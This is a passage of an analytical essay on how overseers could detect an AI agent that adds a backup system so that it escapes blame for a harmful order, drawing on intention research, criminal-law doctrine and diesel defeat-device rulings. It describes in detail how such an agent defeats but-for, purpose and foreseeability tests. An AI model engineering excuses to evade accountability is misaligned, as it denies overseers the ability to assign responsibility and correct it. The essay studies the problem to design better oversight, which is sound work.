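Ulterior intent is an intention to do something later. The agent must already be committed to acting in certain foreseeable circumstances, and it must intend the result when it acts. This could apply to an agent that sets up a standby in January and is committed to sending harmful orders whenever they come up. Ashton expects such a commitment to be easier to prove in software with a fixed policy than in a person. He also imagines an agent that deliberately narrows its future choices to one, so that its later act would not count as intentional because it had no alternative. The agent in version B does something similar by keeping its choices open but making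 them all lead to the same loss of power.

### Why the test should not be aimed at the harm

A test of whether the agent intended the household to lose power when it sent the order would clear the agent. This follows from two results that Ward and colleagues prove about their definition of intention.

Under their Theorem 7, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The proof relies on the minimal set. If the outcome would have been the same under the alternative action in some circumstances, guaranteeing it in those circumstances would change nothing, so a minimal set would not include them. It follows directly that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that is the same whatever the agent does (Corollary 8).

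The proof of Theorem 7 establishes something stronger than the theorem. The earlier definition of actual causation could count the order as a cause by holding the contractor's silence fixed, but this proof holds nothing fixed. It shows that the outcome would have been different under the alternative, which is the but-for test applied within the agent's own beliefs. A purpose test aimed at the harm therefore has the same gap as the but-for test.

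Suppose the contractor's standby system never fails, and the agent values cutting off the household at 8 and a prompt order at 1. Sending the order is worth 9. If the agent withholds it, the standby sends it a little later, which is worth 8. Guaranteeing the loss of power adds nothing to that 8, because the household would lose power anyway, but guaranteeing promptness raises it to 9. The definition therefore gives the odd result that the agent intended only that the order be prompt.

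If the standby is less reliable and works 95 per cent of the time, the agent intends the loss only in the 5 per cent of circumstances in which the standby would have failed. If the standby would have worked on the day, the agent again counts as not having intended the loss.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case devised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Smith dead and is ready to persuade Jones to shoot him if Jones does not poison him first. Jones poisons Smith without any prompting. If Black's plan was certain to work, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, even though he intended it. They can still treat the death as intended because Jones is unsure what Black would do. The agent in version B has no such doubt, because it built the standby itself. If it is certain that the standby would work, then under their definition it also has no intent to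 affect the loss of power, for the same reason as before.

An overseer can repair the test in two ways. The first is to apply it to the agent's whole policy, comparing "set up the standby and send the order" with "do neither". The loss of power then depends on the choice, so Corollary 8 no longer applies. Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy. The second, for several separate decisions or several agents, is to use the broader framework in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). The paper shows that this framework can express earlier models of blame and intent.

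Testing the whole policy fails when somebody else built the standby, as it did in the causal tests. It can also miss the evasion. An agent in version B may not want to cut anyone off and may see the loss of power as a side effect of collecting debts, as the agent in version A might. Both agents would then pass a test for intended harm.

The better repair is to apply the test to the loss of attribution, meaning that a harm, if one occurs, cannot be attributed to the agent. Under a but-for rule, adding the standby does affect this outcome, so Theorem 7 does not rule out the test and the calculation for the four cases applies.

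If a rule targets the attempt to escape responsibility, an overseer doesn't have to wait for a harm, and the excuse doesn't have to work. An agent that believes its overseers use the but-for test has still tried to escape responsibility, even if they actually use a better test. Criminal law treats attempts similarly. As Ashton explains, a person in England can be guilty of attempting an impossible crime if they have gone beyond mere preparation. Setting up a standby might be mere preparation for cutting off a household, but the attempt to escape responsibility is complete once the standby is running.

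### Mixed motives

The case for a purpose test is that it spares version A. The agent in that version put no value on the excuse, so q is 0 and no guarantee about the excuse could affect its choice. It can build whatever backup the outages require, even one wired exactly like an evader's.

Many real designers will fall between A and B. An engineer who adds a standby after a series of crashes may also be pleased that it reduces the company's legal exposure. A rule could condemn a standby only if the excuse was the sole reason for it, which would catch case 2. The simple excuse-removal test would condemn any standby that the agent would not have added without the excuse, which would catch cases 2 and 3. The full definition would also catch case 4.

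One can argue for clearing case 4, since the outages alone justified the standby and an honest engineer would have built the same thing. But an agent that is allowed to seek excuses whenever they come with useful equipment will find many opportunities, because most backups are useful.

The full definition has its own problem when backups are cheap. Suppose the standby in case 1 costs 0.1 instead of 2, so its net value is 5.4. If reliability were guaranteed without the standby, the agent would get only 5, so it would still add the standby. It would skip the standby only if both reliability and the excuse were guaranteed, which is worth 5.5. Under the full definition, the agent now intends the excuse as well, although it still values reliability ten times as highly. In general, the agent intends the excuse whenever reliability and the excuse would each justify the standby on their own. Almost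 any liking for the excuse would justify a backup that takes a few lines of configuration, so the full definition could produce many false positives.

The two standards may therefore suit different decisions. The excuse-removal test seems the fairer basis for penalizing a design. The full definition is more useful for deciding how far to trust the agent, where a stronger liking for the excuse can count for more.

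### Agents without a settled purpose

All of this assumes that s and q exist and do not change. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition, which infers intent from how an agent changes its behaviour when someone fixes an outcome. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent always responds optimally to the fixed outcome and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

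In one of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and harmless. If the second explanation is right, the test altered the goals it was supposed to measure. An agent that values an excuse at 0.5 under one prompt and 10 under another would move from case 1 to case 4 even if its standby stayed the same.

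Other agents may have no representation of responsibility. Some systems learn which actions earn reward without explicitly predicting what those actions will cause. Ashton also raises the possibility that an algorithm could avoid intending a crime by misjudging how likely the result is. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid knowing a fact as if they knew it, but that approach works less well if training produced the ignorance and nobody chose it.

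Training could produce an engineered excuse without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains agents with a penalty each time their overseers find them responsible for a harm under the but-for test. Agents that happen to add backups will receive fewer penalties, so training will strengthen the habit. The finished agent might add backups routinely, with no thought of excuses. The backups would exist because they defeat the but-for test, but the agent would still pass a purpose test.

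A simpler system has shown that an agent need not intend what its training rewarded. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues point out that, by the behavioural definition, the agent did not intend to get coins, even though training had rewarded it for getting them.

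One response is to look for the developer's purpose instead. Singapore's Court of Appeal did something similar in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that two companies' programs had made at about 250 times the going rate. The programs were deterministic, so the court examined what the programmer had known and intended when he set the price months earlier. The court did not find that he had meant to exploit a mistake, and the trades stood. But no programmer writes a habit that emerges from training, and Ashton cites a commentator who doubts that the court's reasoning extends to systems that learn.

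A rule that requires a purpose cannot be enforced if nobody had that purpose. Ashton describes a similar gap in American constitutional law. Under *Washington v. Davis*, a law with a racially discriminatory effect is unconstitutional only if the legislature adopted it in order to discriminate, so a decision-maker incapable of intent could never fail the test. The functional view that Gervais and Nay defend would let a court impute a purpose to the system, which could settle who pays. But if the court imputed that purpose to every agent whose standby defeats the but-for test, it would condemn version A along with version B.

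The developer in the training example is harder to excuse, because it chose to train on its overseers' verdicts and could have found out which test they used. It may not have wanted its agents to add backups for that reason, but it could perhaps have foreseen that they would.

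## Tests of foreseeability: what the designer should have known

Redundancy fails a foreseeability test if the maker knew, or should have known, that it would defeat responsibility for a harm. Overseers would not have to prove why the maker added the backup, so the test could catch backups that training produces without anyone intending an excuse. But honest engineers also know a good deal about what their backups do, so their designs could easily fail too.

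Criminal law has a similar problem, because people sometimes create the situation that gives them a defence. Lawyers have long argued about which state of mind at that earlier time should make a person lose the defence.

### Four states of mind

Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, imagines a man who wants to burn his enemy's farm. He sets a forest fire that threatens a nearby town, then burns the farm as a firebreak and saves the town. The necessity defence permits an otherwise criminal act that prevents a greater harm, so burning the farm, considered by itself, qualifies.

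Many American states take the defence away from people who caused the emergency, but they disagree about how much fault this requires. Under a Colorado statute that Robinson criticizes, people lose the defence if their conduct led to the emergency, even if they were blameless. New York requires some fault. DeGirolami (2009) reports in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* that Arizona requires at least recklessness. In his survey, he found no state that expressly allows the defence to someone who created the emergency on purpose.

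The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have partly adopted, ranks states of mind from purpose down to negligence. The table applies this scale to the standby example, treating the excuse as the result in question.

| State of mind | What it means here | Version A (honest) | Version B (evasive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent adds the standby in order to gain an excuse | No | Yes |
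| Knowledge | The agent is practically certain that the standby will provide one | No, because it never considered the matter | Yes |
| Recklessness | The agent consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Negligence | The agent should be aware of such a risk, and its failure is a gross departure from reasonable care | Depends on whether the risk was justifiable | Yes |

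Version A passes the knowledge standard only because the agent gave no thought to responsibility. An equally honest agent that had studied its overseers' rules before adding the same standby would fail. A standard based on knowledge alone therefore penalizes engineers for understanding their systems and discourages them from investigating.

The Code's rules on created defences are inconsistent. Under its necessity provision, someone who recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency loses the defence only against charges for which that level of fault is enough. A careless camper who has to burn a field to stop a fire he started might be guilty of negligent burning, but not of intentional arson. The provision does not mention people who create the emergency on purpose. Robinson points out that, read literally, it lets them keep the defence. DeGirolami thinks courts should read it as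 denying them the defence against charges of intentional crimes.

Duress is a defence for people who commit crimes under threats that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. Under the Code, people who negligently put themselves in that position lose the defence only against charges of negligence, but those who did so recklessly lose it altogether. People who use deadly force in self-defence lose that defence only if they provoked the attack with the purpose of causing death or serious injury.

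Matching the fault to the charge, as the necessity provision does, would suit a harm rule. An agent that carelessly set up a standby could lose its excuse under a rule against careless harm but keep it under a rule against deliberate harm. Overseers could then criticize the agent for carelessness without treating it as though it had tried to evade the rule.

But fault must concern a particular event. In another of Robinson's cases, a camper's defective muffler starts a forest fire, and the camper burns a field to contain it. He may have been careless about having a bad muffler, about its throwing sparks, about a spark starting a fire, about the fire reaching a town, or about having to burn the field. He could be careless about some of these and not others. Likewise, the agent that adds a standby might foresee that the contractor will resend orders, that some orders will be mistaken, or that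 a mistaken order might reach someone on a ventilator. What it foresees concerns an excuse only if it also foresees that nobody will be answerable when that happens.

### Judging the set-up by itself

Robinson would let the arsonist keep his defence for burning the farm to make a firebreak. Once the forest is alight, society wants somebody to make one, and a man who expects punishment for it may let the town burn. It would also be strange to deny him a defence that a neighbour who helped him burn the same field would have. And if his act were unlawful, the farm's owner could lawfully stop him. Robinson would instead punish the man for starting the forest fire, according to his state of mind at that time about burning the farm. He is guilty of burning the farm intentionally if he started the fire to bring that about, and recklessly if he only knew that it might happen.

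Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, argues that there was never a theoretical puzzle, because a person can be blameless at one time and culpable at an earlier one. In one example, Alice breaches a dam so that she will have to divert the river onto Ben's farm to save a town. She is right to divert the river but culpable for making it necessary. In another, Frank wants to kill Frida and visits a gang in the hope that its members will threaten to kill him unless he kills her. He has a duress defence for the killing, but he had already begun a plan to murder her when he went to the gang.

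In the standby example, the set-up and the order also happen at different times, but the comparison fails in two ways. First, the firebreak saves a town, whereas cutting off a ventilator patient saves no one, so overseers lose nothing by removing the agent's excuse. Second, the excuse is closer to what Robinson calls a failure-of-proof defence, because it rests on a missing element of the offence, here causation, and not on a good reason for the act.

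Second, the arsonist's fire led to the burning of the farm, but the agent's standby never acted. If overseers accept the agent's excuse for the order and then look for a harm that the set-up caused, they may find none. If the agent would not have dared to send the order without the standby, however, its set-up did lead to the loss of power. Otherwise, Robinson's proposal could leave the agent guilty of an attempt at most. He rejects that outcome in his own cases because, he argues, it would give criminals a way to limit their liability.

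Alexander's version doesn't require finding a result, because he holds that an act's consequences don't affect its culpability. He looks at the risks the actor believed the act would create and the reasons for creating them. If we consider risk alone, though, the agent in version B could be cleared of both acts. When it added the standby, it expected to send its own orders anyway, so the standby added little danger. When it sent the order, the standby was already waiting, so the order also added little danger. Judging each act at its own time leaves the same gap as applying the but-for test to each step separately.

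The agent's reasons close that gap if it set up the standby as part of a plan to cut the household off, much as Frank's visit was part of a plan to kill Frida. They are less decisive if it had no victim in mind and wanted an excuse for whatever it might do later. Alexander thinks that a woman who walks through a park at night because she has a gun, ready to shoot anyone who tries to rape her, is not culpable for the walk. It is no crime to expect to need a defence, but hers would be a good one whenever she used it, whereas the agent in version B is preparing an excuse for acts that ought to have none. That makes its purpose culpable even before it has chosen a victim.

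Setting up a standby is also lawful, so it is unclear what the overseers would be punishing. Robinson replies with the case of a man who writes to a violent acquaintance, falsely claiming to have the acquaintance's stolen watch. He wants to provoke an attack so that he can kill the acquaintance in self-defence. Sending the letter is not an offence in itself, but sending it in order to kill is enough for liability, just as carrying tools can become attempted burglary if the carrier means to break in. This argument supports condemning version B's lawful set-up, but mainly because of its purpose. It gives much less support to condemning an engineer who merely foresaw the excuse.

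### Taking the excuse away

DeGirolami defends the states that remove the defence. He adapts a case he argued as a prosecutor. Joe, who is drunk, drives Jane to hospital because she has a severe head wound, and he pleads necessity when the state charges him with drunk driving. Jane says Joe stabbed her with a broken bottle, and Joe says he bumped into her by accident. DeGirolami thinks it matters who is right, because calling an act justified means it deserves approval. People who knowingly committed the crime that made the act necessary have not earned that approval as a blameless rescuer has.

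He would therefore presume that the defence is unavailable to anyone who purposely, knowingly or recklessly committed a crime that directly caused the emergency. The state of mind must relate to that earlier crime, so Joe need not have meant to create a reason for driving drunk. Negligence would not be enough, because a negligent person has not consciously chosen to do wrong. Defendants could rebut the presumption with some evidence that they lacked the required state of mind, that their crime did not directly cause the emergency, or that the harm they avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the harm they did. Prosecutors would then have to disprove the justification beyond reasonable doubt.

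This scheme would spare version A, which involved no earlier wrong. Read literally, it would also spare version B, because adding a backup is not a crime. But DeGirolami suggests that when people lawfully provoke an attack so that they can fight back, their plan taints their self-defence. A harm rule could adopt that view by explicitly forbidding agents to engineer excuses, but it would then rely on purpose again.

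His definition of "direct cause" has another weakness if a harm rule borrows it. Earlier conduct counts only if the emergency would not have occurred without it. Suppose the agent sets up two standbys on different days. If it had skipped either one, the other would still have given it an excuse, so neither set-up counts as a direct cause. An agent could therefore protect an engineered excuse by duplicating it, unless the overseers considered both set-ups together.

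Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, also prefers removing the defence, but for practical reasons. He describes the theorists' position as a puzzle because it treats a lawful act, such as taunting someone, as a crime when it is done with the intention of acting lawfully in self-defence and leads to a lawful killing. He answers the puzzle by treating the schemer's intention as conditional, but argues that the theorists' approach still fails to hold schemers liable for a wide variety of offences, a problem that barring the defence avoids.

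Finkelstein and Katz (2008), in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, explain one way that tracing liability back to an earlier act can fail. Burglary requires entering a building. Suppose a man has himself hypnotized so that he will commit a burglary in a trance. When he visited the hypnotist, he was responsible for his actions but was not entering a building, and by the time he entered the building he was no longer responsible. Liability for homicide is easier to trace back, because homicide consists of causing a death in any way.

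The wording of a harm rule matters for the same reason. Under a rule against causing a loss of power, an earlier act can count if it led to the loss. Under a rule against sending a disconnection order to a household with a ventilator, the agent in the standby example has no excuse, because it sent the order and the rule doesn't depend on causation. But an agent that stayed silent and let the contractor's system act wouldn't break this second rule, because neither staying silent nor setting up a standby counts as sending an order. The rule would need a separate clause for harms that an agent arranges for another system to cause.

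Removing the excuse works well for version B, but it is a poor general way to handle the order itself. If an agent lost its excuse only when the set-up was culpable, the agent in version A would not be responsible for stopping a ventilator, because its standby was set up honestly. The better causal tests avoid that result, and under them state of mind matters only to whether the standby itself was a wrong.

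### Objective standards for AI systems

Applying this scale to software assumes that software has states of mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, doubt that it does in the sense the law requires. If liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, people could escape liability by having programs act for them. They therefore propose objective standards. The law can presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which needs no fault. These standards would apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs.

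This covers the case of an agent that learned to add backups in training and has no representation of responsibility. But the presumption that foreseeable consequences are intended has the same flaw as oblique intent. A court that applied it mechanically would find that even the agent in version A intended the excuse.

Gervais and Nay disagree and hold that current agents show enough signs of purpose for the law to use. If they are right, courts need not give up a purpose test just because an agent lacks a human mind. They could examine how the agent chose among its options to decide what it was trying to do.

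Both positions let a court attribute an intention without settling what goes on inside the machine, but they rely on different evidence. A court that infers intention from an agent's choices can clear version A if the agent would have built the standby anyway, whereas a court that presumes intention from foreseeable results cannot. Inference is the better way to decide whether a standby was an engineered excuse, where there is enough evidence to draw it. Objective standards are better suited to deciding who should pay for harm when no purpose can be found.

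### What every competent engineer foresees

The main objection to a foreseeability test is that it would condemn version A and most other fault-tolerant systems if foreseeing the excuse were enough for condemnation. Any competent engineer who knows the but-for test can foresee that a working backup will defeat it. Designs with the most reliable backups would also fare worst, since a more reliable backup makes the excuse more certain.

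The Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence are narrower, because they cover only unjustifiable risks. A harm rule could narrow foreseeability in at least three ways.

**Foreseeing a specific harm.** Suppose the supplier keeps a register of customers who depend on medical equipment, and the agent sets up a standby that resends orders without checking the register. The agent should have foreseen that a mistaken order might reach someone on it. Requiring this foresight is sensible for safety, but it does not detect evasion. An honest agent that forgot the register fails the requirement, while an evasive agent meets it by checking the register in January, when nobody on it was at risk, and sending its order in November, after a patient had moved in.

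A designer could be at fault for foreseeably making it harder to establish who did what if a simple precaution would have prevented this. Robinson describes a Massachusetts case, *David v. Larochelle* (1936), in which a sheriff left the name and the time off a court summons and then arrested the man for failing to appear. The court held that the arrest was lawful but made the sheriff pay for the damage his careless paperwork had caused. Similarly, a harm rule could accept the standby system but penalize the agent for failing to record which system sent each order.

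Such a record would let overseers use a better definition of cause, but it would not fix the but-for test. To fix the test, the designer could use the standby described earlier, which does not act when the agent reports that it is deliberately withholding an order. With that standby, if the agent in version B had refused and reported its refusal, the household would have kept its power. The agent's order would then count as a but-for cause, provided that the overseers compared it with a reported refusal.

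An honest engineer who is trying to stop orders from going missing has little reason to design for deliberate refusals, so it would be harsh to call the omission negligent. That would change if the developer or a regulator had published the measure as a standard. An engineer who ignored it could then fairly be blamed, without anyone having to decide how much the engineer should have foreseen. The standard would remove version B's excuse while leaving version A's protection against crashes in place.

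**Unreasonable risk.** A formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947 treats it as negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose the supplier sends 10,000 orders a year, and the standby reduces the number that go missing from 100 to 1. If each missing order costs £20, the standby saves £1,980. It costs £300 to run, and the blurring of responsibility causes an expected loss of £500, because nobody corrects mistakes that nobody answers for. A record of who sent each order would cost £50 and reduce that loss to £100. (These figures are invented too.)

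| Design | Savings | Running costs | Expected loss from blurred responsibility | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby without a record | £1,980 | £300 | £500 | £1,180 |
| Standby with a record | £1,980 | £350 | £100 | £1,530 |
| Standby with a record, servers never fail | £0 | £350 | £100 | −£450 |

It was reasonable to add the standby, which is worth having even without a record, but unreasonable to leave out the record, because spending £50 on it would have prevented a loss of £400. A test of unreasonable risk therefore lets us reject one feature of a design and accept the rest, which a test of foreseeability alone does not. An evasive agent whose servers never crashed also fails the test, because its standby has no savings to offset its costs.

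A test that weighs only costs and benefits does not catch an evasive agent whose servers did crash. That agent has the same costs and benefits as the honest one, so the test must treat them alike. The overseer must also put a price on lost responsibility, and one who set it at £5,000 would condemn the standby without a record in both versions. Weighing a design this way comes close to a necessity test, which checks whether a legitimate need required it.

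### The developer's liability and the agent's choices

These problems are less serious if the rule decides what a developer owes after a harm. Abungu (2026) analyses foreseeability at three stages of a negligence claim. Broadly, a court considers whether the defendant should have foreseen danger to people like the victim (duty), whether a reasonable person would have taken more care (breach), and whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless (proximate cause).

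The developer that trained its agents with penalties based on the but-for test could foresee that electricity customers would suffer if its agents made mistakes, so duty is probably the easiest stage. On breach, a reasonable developer might have compared agents trained with and without the penalty to see whether it led to more backups. A developer that skipped this easy comparison is in a weaker position than one that made it and found no increase.

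Proximate cause is harder to establish. The developer carelessly trained its agents to use backups as an excuse, but the ventilator stopped because an agent sent a mistaken order. If the agent would have sent that order even without a backup, the training did not cause the injury. It made it harder to hold anyone responsible, which negligence law does not usually treat as an injury in itself. A claim about the mistaken order may succeed, but to act against the training, a regulator would probably need a separate duty, such as one to test for the habit or keep records.

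Criminal law offers some support for holding the developer responsible even if the agent had no purpose. Robinson notes that people can be liable for crimes they bring about through someone who is not responsible, and he treats people who disable themselves the same way. In *Fain v. Commonwealth*, an 1879 Kentucky case, a man who knew he became violent when woken fell asleep with a weapon in a hotel's public room and killed someone. The court knew of no law that let it punish him for going to sleep there. Robinson would convict him of reckless homicide because he knew the danger when he lay down. A developer that knows of its agents' habit and deploys them anyway is in a similar position, but only if the habit leads to the harm.

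Some false positives are also acceptable in a rule that makes the developer liable. A company that has to pay for a harm even though its standby was honest may buy insurance or improve its records, and it will usually keep the standby if the savings are large enough. But an agent applies a constraint on its own choices before it builds anything, so if the constraint forbids every backup that foreseeably blurs responsibility, the agent will leave out the standby.

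"Should have known" is also a poor instruction to give an agent. A court can use it to judge conduct afterwards, but an agent cannot avoid a consequence it has failed to notice. The agent could instead follow a procedure before adding a backup. It could check whether the backup would obscure who caused a harm, set up a record of which system acts, include a way to turn the backup off, and tell its supervisors about any remaining problem. An honest agent could do this with little effort and still keep the backup. The constraint should not penalize the agent for discovering a problem, because then the agent would do better not to check.

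## Emission-control software judged by purpose and by necessity

A necessity test permits a suspect design only if it serves a legitimate need that no less harmful design would meet. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has applied a strict version of this test to software in diesel cars. In July 2026 the High Court in London judged similar software by its purpose instead, and the judge recorded what she would have decided under a broader test. These rulings are probably the closest courts have come to trying both approaches on the same kind of design.

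Emission-control software determines how thoroughly a car limits its pollution. It is not redundancy, and a manufacturer that abuses it misleads a laboratory test rather than hiding who caused a harm. But the courts faced a problem much like that of versions A and B, because an honest engineer and an evasive one may both turn the pollution controls down in the same weather.

### Why an engine may need less cleaning

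A diesel engine burns fuel in hot, compressed air. Some of the nitrogen in that air combines with oxygen to form nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage health. Most of the disputed software controls exhaust gas recirculation (EGR). In EGR, a valve sends some of the exhaust, which has little oxygen left, back into the engine's air intake (Cockerill, 2026, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*). The fuel then burns with less oxygen and at a lower temperature, so less NOx forms. The car's computer adjusts the valve from moment to moment.

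Recirculation also makes combustion less efficient, so the car uses more fuel and produces more soot and carbon monoxide. In some conditions the engine cannot take much recirculated gas. Diesel is harder to ignite in cold air, so too much EGR can make combustion unstable. In hot weather, too much EGR can cause overheating and soot. The engine also needs more fresh air at high speeds, because the fuel has less time to burn, and under heavy load, because it burns more fuel. Every manufacturer at the London trial reduced EGR at high speeds and loads, and both sides accepted that engines need some reduction in extreme temperatures.

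They disagreed about where the reduction should start. A manufacturer that turns EGR down at 17 °C may be protecting the engine, or it may be accepting more NOx to save fuel and make the car livelier. The software works the same way in both cases, reading a temperature and moving a valve.

Manufacturers also knew exactly when regulators would measure emissions. The official test for the cars in these cases was the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds that a car follows in a laboratory for just under 20 minutes, at between 20 and 30 °C. Volkswagen's original software had one mode for this test and another for the road, as the CJEU's *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (2022) describes. In road mode, the cars used less EGR and exceeded the legal NOx limit. Another manufacturer reportedly used a cruder method, cutting EGR sharply after 22 minutes.

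In October 2015, the German regulator ordered Volkswagen to remove the two-mode software. The replacement software set exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) according to the outside temperature, with none below −9 °C, 85 per cent between −9 and 11 °C, and full EGR only above 15 °C. The regulator approved this version in June 2016. The new software did not detect the emissions test, but the test always took place at temperatures where EGR was fully on.

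### The definition and its exception

Under Article 3(10) of EU Regulation 715/2007, a defeat device is any element of a car's design that meets three conditions:

1. It senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed or any other parameter.
2. It does so "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" part of the emission control system.
3. It makes that system less effective in conditions that may "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use".

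Article 5(2) prohibits such devices, with three exceptions. The main one, Article 5(2)(a), applies where protecting the engine against damage or accident, and operating the vehicle safely, justify the need for the device. The others cover devices that work only while the engine is starting, and devices whose operating conditions are substantially included in the official test. This last exception makes sense because the test results then reflect the device's effect on emissions.

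The word "purpose" in the definition can be read in two ways. Read literally, it means the purpose of the sensing, which is to adjust the emission controls. Any valve controlled by a thermometer has that purpose, even if its designer never thought about the test. Honest designs are then lawful only if an exception applies. A court could instead require a purpose of treating the test differently from the road. Most honest designs would then fall outside the definition and wouldn't need an exception. The CJEU took the literal reading, and the High Court took the narrower one.

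### A strict test of necessity

In the CJEU's *GSMB Invest* (2022), an Austrian buyer wanted to cancel its purchase of a Volkswagen. After a software update, the car cleaned its exhaust fully only at outside temperatures between 15 and 33 °C and altitudes below 1,000 metres. Beyond those limits, exhaust gas recirculation fell gradually to zero. The seller replied that every manufacturer of diesel cars of that generation used a temperature window, and that the German regulator considered it lawful.

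The CJEU found it sufficient that the software sensed temperature and altitude in order to adjust EGR, and did not ask why Volkswagen had chosen the limits it did. The court took "normal" use to mean real driving conditions in the EU, where temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are ordinary. The software was therefore a defeat device, and was legal only if the engine-protection exception applied.

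The CJEU read that exception strictly. The device must prevent an immediate risk of damage or accident to the engine, serious enough to create a specific hazard when the car is driven. Clogging and ageing do not count, because they are foreseeable results of normal use. The device must also be the only technical solution available when the regulator approves the car. A manufacturer cannot show that it had no alternative by citing research costs, expensive parts or more frequent maintenance.

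The seller and the German government had argued that deposits could jam the EGR valve and cause a sudden loss of power while the driver was overtaking. The seller added that a jammed valve could start a fire. The CJEU left the national court to decide whether the device met such a need. But it held that, whatever the national court decided, no device that operates for most of the year in normal driving can qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the prohibition.

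This limit goes beyond necessity, since a device that is the only way to prevent engine fires could still be unlawful if the danger arises too often. The limit prevents manufacturers from turning the exception into the normal way of running a car, and it is easier to check than a claim about engineering need. But a court may also condemn a design that its maker added for a good reason and could not have replaced with anything better.

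### A test of purpose

About 1.6 million car owners brought the English claims, and Cockerill gave judgment on 10 July 2026. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, and about 40 alleged devices. Nobody alleged that any of these cars contained Volkswagen's two-mode software. The owners argued that emission controls should work on the road more or less as they do in the test, in temperatures from −15 to 40 °C. Cockerill observed that, on this view, all or nearly all diesel cars of that period contained an illegal device. She thought some manufacturers went almost as far the other way and would have permitted anything that passed the test.

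The CJEU's rulings since Brexit do not bind English courts, so she was free to depart from *GSMB Invest*. Under her definition, a defeat device detects at least one feature of the test or of its boundary and "objectively operates with the purpose of" making the emission controls work better in the test than on the road. The boundary wording covers software that recognizes conditions close to the test's without identifying the test itself.

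Two devices met this definition. The first, in a Mercedes, lowered the target coolant temperature from 95 °C, where a wax thermostat normally opens, to 70 °C. The owners said that this reduced NOx and delayed other software that would have cut exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) as the engine warmed. The device worked only when the air was between 15 and 35 °C, the oil was below 81 °C and the engine was running fairly slowly. The official test lasts 1,180 seconds, and if the engine started at between 20 and 30 °C, a timer switched the device off after 1,300 to 1,600 seconds.

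Mercedes replied that, under the same conditions, the device worked the same way in the laboratory and on the road. After a start at 20 °C, it ran for seven minutes beyond the end of the test, and it had switched on during a road test at 16 to 19 °C. Cockerill accepted these points but found that the timer and temperature limits together restricted the device to conditions close to those of the test. The trial's test drives showed little activity outside those conditions.

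Constable (2026) lists her other grounds in a later judgment, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*. Mercedes's engineering expert had no credible explanation for the device, there were few relevant documents, and the German regulator had also found against the company. The regulator's finding deserves less weight than the rest because a German court had since annulled it. The timer is the most persuasive evidence, since nobody could identify a purpose for it other than the test.

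A laboratory comparison with the device switched off found no material difference in NOx during the test. Mercedes lost even though nobody had proved that the device was effective. We should expect this from a purpose test, under which an attempt at evasion can be condemned even if it fails.

The second device, in some Peugeot and Citroën cars, split the main injection of fuel into two. It came on only when seven conditions were met, and all seven coincided with the most demanding part of the test, which imitates motorway driving. A timer limited its use on each journey, and in road testing it ran for only one second. Cockerill found that its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, and not merely to lower NOx in the test. She condemned it anyway, because the way it worked gave the most benefit in the test.

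### Motive, or what the device is built to do

Published accounts of the judgment suggest different meanings of "purpose". Brick Court Chambers, a group of barristers, reports the definition with the word "objectively", which suggests that a court should look at the device. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) quotes the phrase "intentional and/or impermissible purpose", which suggests that a court should consider what the manufacturer intended. The court's press summary, the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), uses "objectively" in one point and "an intention" in the next.

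In the judgment, Cockerill presents the requirement of an intentional or impermissible purpose as following from the objective definition. The two fit together in her findings on individual devices because what a device is built to do matters much more there than why the manufacturer wanted it.

The split-injection device is the clearest evidence for this reading, since the court ruled against it despite its respectable main aim. Mercedes lost without calling witnesses to say what its engineers had been thinking. The owners asked Cockerill to infer that Mercedes cut EGR on the road mainly to save fuel and make its cars sportier, but she refused to draw such broad inferences. She also noted that the manufacturers' reasons for their settings were not necessarily at issue in this trial. Those reasons belong to a separate cartel claim, and the owners' allegations of deceit will also be heard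 at a later trial.

Cockerill did not condemn a design merely because its engineers had the test in mind. Some Renault and Nissan cars have a trap that stores NOx and needs regular purging. An expert accepted that engineers had chosen two of the speed ranges that trigger a purge, 66 to 72 and 94 to 102 km/h, to ensure reliable purges during the test. Cockerill cleared the Nissan trap because the same settings applied in ordinary driving, and outside towns it purged more often than in the test.

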